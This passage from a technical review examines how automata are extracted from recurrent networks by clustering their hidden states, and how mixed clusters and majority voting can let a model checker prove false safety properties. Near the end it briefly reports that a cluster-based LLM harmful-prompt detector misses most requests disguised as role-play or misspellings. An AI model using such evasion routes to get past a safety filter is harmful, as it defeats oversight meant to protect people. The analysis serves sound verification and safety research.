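For regular languages, the hidden states usually contain enough information to identify the automaton state. Logistic regression separated the states perfectly in 91% of the networks. According to Muškardin and colleagues, an earlier study, *Representing Formal Languages* (Michalenko et al., 2019), found that linear functions could decode automaton states from the hidden states of Elman networks, but sometimes only after grouping several automaton states together.

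Finding the states without labels is harder. K-means was perfect in only 49 networks when it used as many clusters as the automaton has states, and in 783 (58%) when it used eight times as many. Trained networks evidently keep several groups of hidden states for each automaton state. The textbook way of building an automaton into an Elman network also does this, producing a separate cluster for each pair of a state and the symbol just read. The extra clusters do no harm because minimisation merges them later, but an analyst who doesn't know how many states the automaton has cannot tell whether there are enough clusters.

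Even with 8n clusters, k-means often mixes states that can be separated. In at least 452 networks, it mixed states that flat boundaries separated perfectly. The mixing was mostly slight, with a mean weighted ambiguity of 0.018. In a four-state language, a clustering would get this score if about an eighth of the vectors were in clusters split 95 to 5 between two states and the rest were in pure clusters, which would misplace about one vector in 160. The worst score was 0.67, which is higher than the score for an even split between two of four states.

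Ambiguity also varied with the type of network, and GRUs had the lowest. In the 278 GRU networks whose states both linear classifiers separated perfectly, the ambiguity of k-means with 8n clusters never exceeded 0.034. Elman networks with ReLU units had the highest ambiguity, perhaps because their activations have no upper limit. Tanh units level off near −1 and 1, where hidden states can gather.

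The hypothesis mostly fails on context-free languages. K-means with 8n clusters was perfect for only 16 of the 600 networks when the target included stack information, and for ten when it was the location alone. The mean weighted ambiguity was between 0.23 and 0.25, more than ten times the figure for regular languages. No finite set of clusters could capture the whole stack, but there are only a few locations, so this limit does not explain the result for them. Even logistic regression, which was trained on the labels, separated the locations perfectly in just 43 networks. All 600 networks were more than 80% accurate, so they were not failing at the task itself.

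### Why the best score is partly trivial

Mean shift at its finest setting was perfect for 99% of the networks on regular languages, and it was the only clustering method to pass the study's statistical test for low ambiguity. This is partly because it hardly grouped anything. Mean shift is slow, so Muškardin and colleagues ran it on a quarter of the data, around 2,500 vectors per network. It found up to about 1,500 clusters, which is fewer than two vectors per cluster on average. A clustering that puts every vector in its own cluster always has zero ambiguity, even though it groups nothing.

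Mean shift still has some support despite this objection. With twice the bandwidth, it averaged 136 clusters of about 18 vectors each and was still perfect for 96% of the networks. The smaller sample helped, though, because a single misplaced vector rules out a perfect score, and misplacing at least one is less likely with 2,500 vectors than with 10,000. Some of those networks also needed far more clusters than the average.

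Among networks trained on regular languages, ambiguity fell as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.80. The same pattern held within single training runs of an Elman network, an LSTM and a GRU, with rank correlations from −0.87 to −0.96. For context-free languages the correlation was −0.01, so more accurate networks did not tend to have less ambiguous clusters.

The correlation for regular languages is encouraging because an engineer can measure accuracy without knowing the automaton. But it covers a wide range of accuracy, including some poor networks. A network intended for a safety-critical system would be at the top of that range, and the trend is weak evidence of how two networks with near-perfect accuracy compare.

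The 2023 preprint of the study includes a more direct test on networks with perfect accuracy. Muškardin and colleagues built automata into Elman networks by hand, added random noise to the weights and retrained the networks until 95 of them reached 100% test accuracy. K-means with 8n clusters separated the automaton states perfectly in 90 of these networks. In the other five, some clusters mixed hidden states from different automaton states, even though the weights had been nearly correct before retraining.

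The preprint and the published paper report the same counts for the 1,350 networks but draw different conclusions. The preprint says the evidence supports the clustering hypothesis in most cases, and its introduction adds that the results should increase confidence in work on verifying recurrent networks. Its discussion, however, warns against relying on the hypothesis alone "in safety-critical applications, like autonomous driving", and suggests additions such as probabilistic automata. The 2024 paper, which includes the context-free results, extends the warning to the analysis of recurrent networks in general. The results on regular languages are enough to support the preprint's narrower warning. k-means mixes states in 42% of networks on tasks with at most twelve states, so nobody can assume that premise 2 holds for a particular network without checking it.

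### How training shapes the clusters

Some of the failures come from the extraction settings. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* used k-means on the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages over two symbols. For each grammar, it trained ten networks and extracted an automaton from each with every k from 3 to 15. The share of these 130 attempts that gave a fully accurate automaton ranged from 50% (grammar 3) to 100% (grammar 1), with an average of 75% across the grammars. Many of the failures were unavoidable because k was too small. The correct automaton for grammar 3 has five states, for example, so three clusters are too few to represent it. Once k was large enough, the starting value of the hidden state made little difference. Network size also mattered, since extraction from a network with five hidden units failed for every k on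 grammar 3.

Two networks with the same perfect accuracy can still differ greatly in their hidden states. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) shows this with a method that first builds a tree with a separate state for every prefix of the sample strings. It then merges two states if the network gives the same answer for both and their hidden vectors point in almost the same direction. The networks, trained on the Tomita grammars, reached 100% accuracy within one or two passes through the training data. As training continued for about 20 more passes, the merged automata tended to shrink, though they occasionally jumped in size. On grammar 6, the method needed far fewer sample strings to find the correct automaton after 20 passes than after two.

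State merging and k-means with 20 clusters both found the correct automaton for grammars 1 to 6. On grammar 7, whose automaton has only four states, k-means produced a one-state automaton with an accuracy of 57%, while state merging averaged 99.6% and found the exact automaton in three of five runs. Both methods worked from the same network, so the hidden states must have contained most of the structure, and k-means lost it by grouping states by distance and then taking majority votes.

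In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) offer an explanation for why further training would pull hidden states together. They trained a ReLU network with 100 units to report whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, using all sequences of up to ten digits. At first the network grew a complete tree, with a separate hidden state for each sequence, in effect memorising the data. When the training error reached zero, the hidden states began to merge until only finitely many remained. At that point the network also became accurate on long sequences, in tests of lengths up to 10,000.

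Their theory considers two sequences whose hidden states lie close together. If the two should give the same output and one already does, the quickest way for training to correct the other is often to move its hidden state towards the first. For an idealised network, the authors derive two conditions for a complete merger. The two sequences must require the same outputs after every continuation in the training data, and

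C < N · G^(n−m)

must hold. N is the number of continuations, n the length of the shortest one, and m the length of the shorter of the two sequences. C is a constant that depends on the network, and G, which is below 1, is the factor by which the untrained network's update shrinks distances. More data, smaller initial weights and longer sequences all make merging easier. With G = 0.5 and n = 0, for example, going from m = 3 to m = 8 raises the right-hand side from 8N to 256N.

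The experiments support the main predictions. All 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged produced identical later outputs. States reached by short sequences often stayed separate, which left the network with redundant states, as the need for 8n clusters suggests. Minimisation reduced the extracted automaton to the two states that the task requires. Results were similar with tanh units and on tasks defined by random automata.

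This account reconciles Casey's clusters with Kolen's. Before training, small random weights make the network contractive, which groups hidden states by recent input. Training then has to separate the states of sequences that must be distinguished for the task, and under the right conditions it merges the states of sequences that are equivalent for the task.

With too little training data or initial weights that were too large, the network still fitted the training set perfectly, but its states kept the tree structure instead of merging. Its accuracy on sequences of 100 digits was 50%, no better than guessing. The boundary between merging and not merging was sharp. Premise 1 can therefore be false for a network with a perfect training score, although in this case a test on longer sequences would have revealed the problem at once.

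Engineers can also train a network so that its hidden states form clusters. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (Oliva and Lago-Fernández, 2020) adds random noise to the input of each tanh unit during training. Almost all of the noise reaches the unit's output when the input is near 0, but only about 1% does when the input is near 3, where tanh is almost flat. Training therefore pushes the outputs towards −1 or 1. The noise is proportional to the unit's previous output, so units with outputs near 0 receive almost none, and a penalty on large weights keeps the outputs of unneeded units near 0.

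The experiments used networks with 20 units, trained on nine regular languages and on addition in bases 2 and 4. On the third Tomita grammar, one network used only four of its units, and its hidden states formed eight compact clusters. Each input symbol took all the recorded points of a cluster into a single other cluster, so the transitions had no conflicts, and minimisation gave the correct five-state automaton. The paper reports correct automata for all the other problems too.

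They then tested stability in two ways. First, they ran 20 networks for each problem on strings of a million symbols, after training on strings of at most 100. Accuracy stayed at 100% throughout on the two languages plotted. A standard LSTM began to fail after about 300,000 symbols on the third Tomita grammar, and much earlier on a language that requires remembering the first symbol. This comparison changes both the type of network and the training method, so it does not isolate the effect of the noise. Second, they pushed the hidden state out of its cluster and let the network continue. The state returned to the centre of the correct cluster within a few steps.

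The second test checks for the property that Casey's theorem describes, and it can find faults that an accuracy test would miss. In the leaking interlock of the previous section, h should stay at 1 after a fault. If the test moves h to 0.9, h falls to 0.891 on the next tick instead of returning towards 1. The test therefore exposes in one tick a leak that takes 69 ticks to cause a wrong output. Recovery in every trial is evidence about the mechanism that keeps states apart, and not just about the answers, though it still comes only from a sample.

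### From small languages to real tasks

The advantage of small formal languages is that the true automaton is known, which provides the state labels needed to compute ambiguity. Experiments on these languages can show that the clustering hypothesis fails in some simple cases, and they can compare training methods under controlled conditions. The failures are more informative for safety than the comparisons. If clustering mixes states on a task with four states, there is no reason to trust it unchecked on a task with thousands.

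These successes are harder to extend to practical networks. The regular languages in the main study have at most twelve states and a few symbols, and the study deliberately left out very large networks, which would have complicated the clustering. It also set each network's size using the number of transitions in the true automaton, which an engineer would not know. Many practical networks read continuous measurements, so they have no finite set of input symbols. Van Rossem and Saxe caution that an automaton may describe a network incompletely in such settings.

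Random test words are another weakness. Suppose a system with two input symbols enters an emergency state only if its first twelve inputs follow one particular pattern. A random word of that length has a 1 in 4,096 chance of reaching the state, so a sample of 2,000 words would probably contain no example of it. The clustering could be perfect on the sample and still have no cluster for the emergency state.

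How far the results apply depends on the task. Muškardin and colleagues expect more ambiguity for natural language than for context-free languages, but they present this as a conjecture because natural language has no agreed formal model to test against. An interlock or a communication protocol is much closer to the regular languages in the study, so the 58% figure is more relevant than the 2.6% to a network that controls one. An analyst cannot tell from either figure which group a given network belongs to. Without a ground-truth automaton, the analyst has only indirect signs, such as conflicting transitions or a hidden state that fails to return after a small push.

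## How ambiguous clusters cause verification errors

Conflicting transitions are a warning that a cluster mixes states, but many extraction methods delete the rarer transition before the model checker runs. If the deleted transition was the dangerous one, the checker can prove a safety property that the network violates.

### From a mixed cluster to a false proof

Suppose a network was trained on the logs of an old interlock that counts faults. The interlock's two-bit counter runs from 0 to 3. A fault adds one, a clear resets the count to 0, a tick changes nothing, and the output is "go" only at 0. A fourth fault overflows the counter to 0, so the machine starts with four faults pending. The network has learned this behavior, including the overflow. The ground-truth automaton has four states, and state 3 is the hazard state because one more fault starts the machine.

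An analyst runs the network on 1,000 sequences of ten symbols and records 10,000 hidden states. Two sensors watch the same part, so faults usually arrive in pairs and a third is rare. The count is 0 for 4,000 of the vectors, 1 for 1,000, 2 for 4,990 and 3 for only ten. Extraction then goes wrong in five steps:

1. The hidden states for counts 2 and 3 lie close together, and k-means puts them in one cluster of 5,000. Counts 0 and 1 each have a pure cluster.
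2. The recordings contain seven faults that arrive while the network is in the mixed cluster. Six of them raise the count from 2 to 3, so the network stays in the cluster. The seventh overflows the counter and takes the network to the cluster for 0.
3. The majority rule keeps the transition seen six times and drops the other.
4. The mixed cluster now behaves exactly like the cluster for 1. Minimisation merges them, which leaves the two-state interlock from the first section.
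5. The model checker proves that the automaton never outputs "go" between a fault and the next clear.

The network does so on the input "fault, fault, fault, fault". Fidelity barely reveals this mismatch, since the automaton and the network disagree on at most one of the 1,000 sequences.

The ambiguity score gives little warning either. The mixed cluster has an ambiguity of

−(0.998 · log₄ 0.998 + 0.002 · log₄ 0.002) = 0.0014 + 0.0090 = 0.0104.

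The ambiguous cluster holds half the vectors and the other clusters score zero, so the weighted ambiguity is about 0.005. That is less than a third of the average for k-means with 8n clusters in the study of 1,350 networks. The score depends on how many vectors are misplaced, so ten in 10,000 hardly affect it, regardless of their consequences.

Majority voting also tends to discard dangerous transitions, because recordings from a working plant consist mostly of safe behaviour. If the dangerous transition is the more common one, the automaton contains the violation, the model checker finds it, and a single run of the network confirms or refutes it. If it is the rarer one, the automaton omits the violation and nothing prompts the analyst to look again.

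Some methods never produce a conflict. Zeng, Goodman and Smyth, in *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks* (1993), set the hidden state to the centre of a cluster, apply an input and find the cluster centre nearest the result. In the example, the centre lies only 1/500 of the way from the average vector for count 2 to that for count 3. A fault applied there would most likely lead back into the same cluster. The analyst would then get the same false automaton, with no discarded transition to investigate.

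### How errors add up over a run

Suppose the automaton has a 0.1% chance at each step of moving to a state that no longer matches the network's. If these chances are independent and mismatches are never corrected, the probability that the two still match after n steps is 0.999ⁿ. That is 98.5% after 15 steps but only 37% after 1,000 steps, which take less than 17 minutes at one step per second. A fidelity test on 15-symbol sequences would therefore show close agreement, even though a mismatch is likely within 1,000 steps.

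Treating errors as independent is convenient but inaccurate. The network is deterministic, so it fails on particular inputs, as the counter does on every fourth fault without a clear. An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to the reliability of a system whose inputs contain a pattern that triggers failures.

Later inputs can also correct a mismatch. In the interlock, a clear takes both the automaton and the network to OK, whatever states they were in before. If each step has a 5% chance of being a clear, the two disagree only about 2% of the time in the long run. But the chance of at least one mismatch in 1,000 steps is still 63%, because a clear can only correct a mismatch after it has happened. For a property of the form "this never happens", the 63% matters more. Some tasks have no such reset. If the task is to track whether the number of ones is odd or even, one wrong state reverses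 every later answer until another error reverses it back.

A network can also correct small errors in its hidden state before they lead to a wrong state. In the sound interlock, h' = tanh(3h + b), each tick shrinks a small error near h = 1 to about 3% of its size. Oliva and Lago-Fernández found that their noise-trained networks recovered this way at all three noise levels tried, on average over every starting cluster and every input string of length five. But recovery depends on where the hidden state is, and near h = 0 the same interlock roughly triples any error on each tick.

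### Kolen's objection

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that extraction can produce an illusory automaton. In automata theory, two situations are the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Clustering instead groups hidden states that are currently close together, even though in some networks nearby states soon diverge.

Kolen's main example is a network of three tanh units that runs without any changing input. It outputs A when the first unit is below zero and B otherwise. Kolen started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. At the seventh step the points lay on both sides of the output boundary, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region the network visits. The network is therefore sensitive to initial conditions, which is one of the marks of chaos.

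Smaller clusters do not help much. In another of Kolen's examples, each step doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. The gap between two nearby numbers doubles each time, so points 0.001 apart are about a quarter of the range apart after eight steps. Halving the width of every cluster delays this separation by only one step. The extracted automaton's transitions therefore seem random even though the network is deterministic.

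The step part of the transfer condition fails for such a region, however finely the analyst divides it. This is a good reason not to assume that an automaton exists, but it doesn't show that extraction fails for every network, because Casey's theorem guarantees suitable regions when a network computes an automaton robustly. The analyst has to take measurements to find out which kind of network they have.

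*An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* presents its experiments as a reply to Kolen, and Wang and colleagues repeat the conclusion that extraction is "very insensitive to the initial conditions of the hidden layer". The ten networks trained for each grammar had different random starting vectors, but with enough clusters this made little difference to the extracted automata. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018), which builds on these experiments, reports that the starting value has a significant influence when there are few clusters.

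Kolen's worry concerns two nearby hidden states inside one trained network, so this reply doesn't address it. The starting vector in these experiments is a fixed part of each network, and training adjusts the weights to suit it. Testing Kolen's worry requires moving a hidden state slightly and checking whether the gap between the moved and original states grows, as Oliva and Lago-Fernández did. Their result answers the worry only for networks trained with noise on small regular languages.

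Repeatable extraction is not enough either. *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (2024) studied 3,600 networks, some only partly trained. They included LSTMs and second-order networks, in which each input symbol in effect has its own weight matrix. On the Tomita languages, the paper reports a standard deviation of 0% for automata extracted from second-order networks and 4% to 7% for those from LSTMs. But a method can make the same mistake every time. In the fault counter, for example, majority voting on almost any similar sample would drop the overflow.

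The other half of Kolen's objection is that the researcher's choice of measurement regions decides what kind of machine a system appears to be. For example, an observer might look at a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel at regular intervals and write *r* or *l* depending on which side of a line the dot is on. The record consists of runs of r's followed by runs of l's, and the two lengths differ by at most one. The set of such runs for wheels of every speed is a context-free language, which no finite automaton recognises. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the language for the same wheels becomes context-sensitive, which is an even harder class.

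This objection has less force for verification than for the study of what a network "really" computes. The network's output function fixes what counts as "go", so the verifier does not choose it. The verifier still chooses the regions, but the transfer condition separates good choices from bad ones. Without such a check, the choice affects the result. Omlin and Giles (1996) acknowledge that their algorithm can extract different automata. Kolen also concedes that the dynamics may not matter if the engineer discards the network and keeps the automaton.

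### Networks that lose their states on long inputs

Zeng and colleagues found instability in networks trained on ordinary regular languages. They used second-order networks with four or five hidden units and training strings of at most 10 to 20 symbols. Clusters formed in every experiment, and k-means recovered the correct automata. But when the networks ran on much longer strings, the clusters drifted towards each other and eventually became indistinguishable in 14 of 15 networks. Das and Mozer's *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction* describes similar drift from one state to another, especially on strings longer than those used in training.

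Zeng and colleagues describe a drift that is nearly the opposite of Kolen's chaos. In their network, states that should stay separate come together, much as in the leaking interlock, whereas in Kolen's, states that start together separate. In both cases the network stops matching the automaton, whose states stay distinct however long the input runs.

*An Empirical Evaluation* reports a large gap between networks and the automata extracted from them. In one task, the networks had to reject every string that contains three zeros in a row. After 40 to 70 passes through the training data, they classified all test strings of up to 15 symbols correctly. On strings of 200 symbols, they were right less than 1% of the time, while the extracted automata were always right. Almost every random string of that length contains three zeros in a row, so the networks were accepting nearly everything they should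 have rejected. A model checker would have correctly proved that the automata reject every string with three zeros in a row, but the same claim about the networks would have been false.

### Repairs that keep an ordinary automaton

Raising the number of clusters, k, until the mixing stops often worked in the study of 1,350 networks. Rare states benefit least, because k-means minimises the sum of squared distances from vectors to their cluster centres. Suppose the 4,990 vectors for count 2 follow a bell curve with standard deviation s along their widest direction, and the ten hazard vectors lie at distance d from them. Splitting the common vectors into two equal clusters lowers the sum by about 3,180s², while giving the hazard vectors their own cluster lowers it by about 10d². Isolating the hazard vectors is therefore the better use of one extra cluster only if d is more than about 18s.

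Adding clusters reduces this ambiguity, but it also makes the automaton larger and leaves fewer observations of each transition. Analysts can't rely on measures of clustering quality to decide when to stop. *An Empirical Evaluation* reports that its measure barely changes once the number of clusters, k, is large, because the extra clusters contain only outliers. In a safety-critical system, those outliers may include the states most relevant to safety.

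A more targeted repair uses conflicting transitions to decide where to split a cluster. Ginn and colleagues do this for transducers, which are automata that write an output string as they read their input. Starting from the initial state, their algorithm looks for an input symbol with two or more outcomes, each seen more often than a set threshold. It trains a classifier to separate the hidden states behind each outcome, splits the cluster along that boundary and rechecks the states that lead into it. It then deletes conflicting transitions that fall below the threshold.

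Thresholds from 2 to 50 were tested and chosen by performance on held-out examples. The overflow in the fault counter occurs once in the sample, so even a threshold of 2 would delete it. With a threshold of zero, the algorithm would separate the overflow from the other six faults and could expose the hazard, but it would also split clusters over every accidental conflict, and on a chaotic network it might never stop splitting.

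A large transducer is a drawback even when it is accurate. For inflecting Cebuano words, the extracted transducer has 280 states and an expert's has 30, but both are 86.5% accurate. On Ingrian, the extracted transducer was 43.8% accurate and the expert's 92.9%. Ginn and colleagues also replace the network's outputs with the correct ones where they know them. This is sensible for building a good transducer, but it can remove the network errors that a verifier needs to find.

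Splitting can only resolve conflicts that appear in the recordings, so it would not have repaired the leaking interlock, whose recordings contained none. Ginn and colleagues generate artificial strings to cover more transitions. Leaving out these strings lowered accuracy by up to eight percentage points on the inflection and pronunciation tasks they tested.

The analyst can also keep both conflicting transitions in the automaton and let the model checker explore each one. A probabilistic automaton would also keep their frequencies. In the fault counter, a fault in the mixed cluster may then lead either back to it or to "go", and the checker finds a violation after three faults. The network outputs "stop" on that input, so the counterexample is spurious, but the real violation occurs one fault later. An analyst who dismisses the counterexample and stops there will miss it, so the useful response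 is to split the cluster and check again.

This repair guards against errors from the majority rule and takes little computation, but it causes false alarms. For a chaotic network, the repaired automaton may allow almost every sequence of outputs, which makes a proof impossible. It also still lacks transitions that never occurred in the recordings.

**Training with discrete states.** Zeng and colleagues instead changed the network so that, after each step, it replaces every hidden value with 0.8 if it is at least 0.5 and with 0.2 otherwise, then feeds the result back. Applying these thresholds only after training did not work. In one example, accuracy on the training set fell from 100% to 85%. A step function has no useful gradient, so to include the thresholds in training, they used the gradient of a smooth curve. Training took about 30% more passes through the data on average.

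The result is a true finite-state machine. On the "no three zeros" language, one network used six states, which minimised to the correct four, and its behaviour could not drift on long strings. Kolen objected that such a network clusters its states only in the way a digital circuit does, and that efficient algorithms for learning regular languages already existed. This is a fair criticism of the learning method, but the resemblance to a digital circuit makes verification easier. A verifier can start from the initial state, try every input from every state reached, and obtain the exact automaton without sampling or voting, so a model checker will find any dangerous rule the network has learned.

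These networks were tiny, and larger ones may have too many states to list. A value very close to 0.5 might also fall on different sides of the threshold on hardware that does arithmetic differently. Only finitely many such values occur, so an analyst who has listed the states can check them all.

Das and Mozer thought these hard thresholds made training too awkward. They treated each hidden state as one of a few true states plus random noise, and replaced it with an average of the true states, weighted towards the likelier ones. With true states at −1 and 1, a hidden value of 0.2 becomes about 0.20 if the assumed noise has a standard deviation of 1, and 0.9999 if the standard deviation is 0.2. The assumed noise shrinks as the training error falls, so the states gradually become discrete. A penalty removes true states that the task does not need.

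On the seven Tomita languages, with ten networks per method and 3,000 test strings, this method made fewer errors than training without clustering, clustering after training, or hard thresholds like those of Zeng and colleagues. It needs a high initial guess at the number of states and sometimes a restart. Until the noise reaches zero, the states are only approximately discrete, so a verifier would have to switch to hard assignments and test the network again.

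Gentler methods solve less of the problem. Ginn and colleagues penalise weights that stretch distances between hidden states, to encourage states that attract their neighbours. The penalty must stay mild, or the network will forget faults, as the contractive interlock h' = h/2 + b does.

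## Probabilistic automata as a remedy for ambiguity

A probabilistic automaton keeps conflicting transitions and records how often each occurred. Muškardin and colleagues describe learning such automata from sequences of clusters as a promising way to reduce the errors that imperfect clustering causes. They have in mind the method Dong, Zhang and colleagues developed in *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (2019). Sequences may help because, even when a cluster mixes two kinds of hidden state, the preceding clusters may still show which kind the network is in.

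### From cluster sequences to an automaton

The method works as follows:

1. Run the network on its training sequences and cluster the hidden states with k-means.
2. Replace each run with its sequence of clusters, followed by the final answer, such as "positive" or "negative".
3. Arrange the sequences in a tree. Each node stands for one possible beginning and carries a count of the sequences that start that way.
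4. Merge nodes that end in the same cluster and have similar futures.
5. Turn the counts into probabilities. If 80 sequences reach a node and 50 of them continue to cluster *a*, that transition gets probability 50/80 = 0.625.

A probabilistic model checker can then compute the chance of reaching any chosen state, including a bad one.

Futures count as similar in step 4 if the probabilities of every possible continuation differ by less than

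√(6ε · log n₁ / n₁) + √(6ε · log n₂ / n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the counts at the two nodes and ε is a constant. The tolerance is wide for small counts because they give unreliable estimates. Dong and colleagues set ε to 64, which is very permissive. With natural logarithms, two nodes with counts of 1,000 get a tolerance of 3.3. Probabilities never differ by more than 1, so these nodes merge whenever they end in the same cluster, whatever their history.

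### How history splits a mixed cluster

The fault counter from the previous section shows what a stricter test can achieve. A fourth fault overflows the counter and starts the machine, and k-means put the hidden states for counts 2 and 3 in one cluster. Suppose the analyst feeds the network random inputs, choosing fault, clear and tick with equal probability, and records each input with the cluster it leads to. The analyst needs to record the inputs because a clear and an overflow both lead to the cluster for 0, but only the overflow is dangerous.

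Under these inputs, two-thirds of the hidden states in the mixed cluster belong to count 2 and one-third to count 3, so a fault in that cluster seems to cause an overflow one time in three. But another fault never causes an overflow after the history "fault, fault" and always causes one after "fault, fault, fault". Given enough recordings, the learner separates these histories and splits the mixed cluster into two states.

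Splitting the mixed cluster into two states changes the computed risk. After three faults, the next input other than a tick is equally likely to be a fault or a clear, so the chance of an overflow before the next clear is 1/2. The automaton gives this figure with the split, but gives 1/4 if the cluster remains one state.

In the original plant recordings, only ten of the 10,000 hidden states belonged to count 3, and one of the ten led to an overflow. With ε at 64, the network would have to visit count 3 more than half a million times before the test separated the two counts based on this difference. However, the merged state keeps the overflow as a rare transition, so a model checker would report that the violation is possible.

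State merging can fail in this way on real learning problems too. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025) describes several such learners in a software library and reports their results on 200 recordings of a faulty car alarm. One of the learned models is correct except that it merges the faulty armed state with the working one.

### Fidelity when the network does the tracking

Dong and colleagues tested their method on an LSTM and a GRU for each of ten tasks. Eight were artificial, covering the seven Tomita grammars and balanced parentheses. The other two were judging whether film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and IMDB were positive. For comparison, they also extracted automata that keep only the most frequent transitions between clusters.

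| Task | Fidelity, probabilistic automaton | Fidelity, most frequent transitions only |
|---|---|---|
| Tomita grammars (average) | 94% | 64% |
| Balanced parentheses | 85% | 55% |
| Rotten Tomatoes reviews | 89% | 64% |
| IMDB reviews | 96% | 62% |

In a second experiment, they requested 99% fidelity and allowed 400 seconds per network. On test data, three of the 20 automata reached the target, and average fidelity was 94%. A method that learns by querying the network scored 3.4 percentage points higher on the artificial tasks, but it ran out of time on the reviews, which have vocabularies of more than 20,000 words.

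These figures are weaker evidence for verification than they seem. To label a review, the method runs the network on it, records the clusters and follows them through the automaton. The network keeps track of the state, and the automaton only has to predict an answer from the recorded clusters. It could do this well even if its transitions poorly predicted which cluster the network enters next. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and say they built the automaton to help people interpret the network, not to make predictions by itself.

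The sizes of the automata also suggest that history often had little effect. Nodes can merge only if they end in the same cluster, so an automaton with k clusters and two possible answers needs at least k + 3 states: a start state, one state per cluster and one per answer. With two clusters, the GRU automata reportedly had the minimum of five states on every dataset. With ten clusters, the parentheses automaton also had the minimum, 13, but the IMDB automaton had 1,505. The IMDB training set contained only 3,730 reviews, so many of those states must be based on very few observations.

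Detecting manipulated inputs is a less demanding use. An attacker who changes a review just enough to flip the network's answer tends to leave the review near the boundary between "positive" and "negative". Dong and colleagues therefore flagged reviews for which the automaton only slightly favored the network's answer over the alternative. They tested this on 1,000 ordinary reviews and 1,000 that an attack program had altered, and measured the results by AUROC, the chance that a random altered review looks more suspicious than a random ordinary one (0.5 is guessing). AUROC reached about 0.85 on Rotten Tomatoes and 0.93 on IMDB. It showed no clear relation to fidelity, so an automaton that detects altered reviews well may still model the network poorly.

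### Markov chains for testing and detection

A simpler approach skips the merging and counts transitions between abstract states to produce a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. *DeepStellar* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2019) builds one by reducing the hidden vectors to the few directions in which they vary most, then dividing the reduced space into a grid of cells, as Omlin and Giles did. The chain leaves out the input symbols. An earlier version, *DeepCruiser* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2018), allowed separate probabilities for different inputs.

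This does not resolve ambiguity the way state merging can. If a cell mixes counts 2 and 3, the chain averages their futures, however long the recordings are. A finer grid may separate them, but it also leaves less data in each cell. For an LSTM that classified handwritten digits, the finest grid in *DeepStellar* had 194,765 visited states and 213,978 transitions, or about 1.1 transitions per state. A typical state therefore has one recorded exit, which gets probability 1.

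The chain is more useful as a record of the cells and transitions the network visited during training. Testers can measure what share of these a set of tests covers, and whether any test reaches a cell not visited in training. Du and colleagues used these measurements to guide an automatic search for digit images that the network misclassifies after small changes. In six hours, a search that favoured new states found 87,596 such images for the LSTM, compared with 2,219 for random testing. For a GRU the difference was smaller, with 69,777 images compared with 19,738.

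They also detected attacks by comparing the cells an input visits with those visited by reference inputs that get the same answer. The best AUROC was 0.89 for a speech recogniser and 0.97 for the digit LSTM. The paper's introduction presents these figures as the share of attacks detected, which AUROC does not measure. The results depended heavily on the grid. A grid of three directions with 80 intervals each gave the best score for the digit LSTM but was no better than guessing on speech.

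Several later tools use similar abstractions. *MARBLE* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2020) measures how robust a network is to altered inputs. *DeepSeer* (2023) replaces the grid with a mixture of bell curves and draws the resulting states as a diagram for debugging. *DeepCover* (2024) adds a way to predict errors while the network runs.

### Hidden states of language models

*LUNA* (2023) extends this kind of analysis to large language models. Most of these models are transformers, which use all earlier text at each step instead of one fixed-size hidden state, but their layers still produce a vector for every token. According to *ReGA* (Wei, Wu and Sun, 2025), *LUNA* needs between hundreds and millions of abstract states to be effective.

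*ReGA* reduces the number of states by using only directions related to safety. It takes vectors from a model's middle layer for a few hundred safe and harmful texts, projects them onto the eight directions in which they vary most, and groups the projected vectors into 32 clusters. It then counts transitions between clusters in the safe texts only. A new text scores well if its last few clusters contained mostly safe examples and the transitions between them were common in the safe texts.

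Across six open models of an older generation, with about seven billion parameters each, AUROC averaged 0.975 for prompts similar to the training examples. On harmful prompts from other collections, accuracy at the main threshold averaged 87%. It fell to 35% when attackers disguised the requests, for example as role-play or with misspellings, and to 14% on the hardest collection. Wei and colleagues describe this as useful protection. It may be, as one layer among several, but a filter that misses about two-thirds of disguised requests cannot support a claim that harmful requests are blocked.

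A finding similar to Kolen's for recurrent networks has appeared in transformers. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) tests clusters of transformer activations against a hidden process with known transition probabilities. When the process was easy to observe, an untrained transformer showed nearly the same transitions as a trained one. Training made a clear difference when the process was moderately difficult to observe, but the advantage disappeared when it was hard to observe. The paper concludes that its evidence does not support describing the transformer's full computation as a Markov chain.

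Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, do not use clusters. They try to locate the first error in a language model's reasoning by looking for an unusual movement of its hidden state. They identify a change in the type of input as the main obstacle to using their detector in practice. Such a change is an obvious risk for detectors built on clusters too.

### Weighted automata

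A weighted automaton generalizes a probabilistic one by allowing any real numbers as weights. It starts with a vector, multiplies it by a matrix for each input symbol, then combines the entries into a single number. This suits networks that output a number instead of a class. *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from RNNs via iterative partitioning and spectral learning* (Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, 2025) reports that Okudono and colleagues (2020) extracted such automata by querying the network and used regression on its hidden states to check whether the automaton and the network agree.

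Wickramasinghe and colleagues propose a variant that tabulates the network's outputs for inputs formed by joining many different beginnings and endings. The rank of the full table, meaning the number of linearly independent rows, equals the number of states in the smallest weighted automaton that computes the network's output. Their algorithm builds an automaton from part of the table and compares it with both the network and a clustering of the hidden states. When it finds a mismatch, it either enlarges the table or splits a cluster. They have not yet implemented the algorithm, so its accuracy is unknown.

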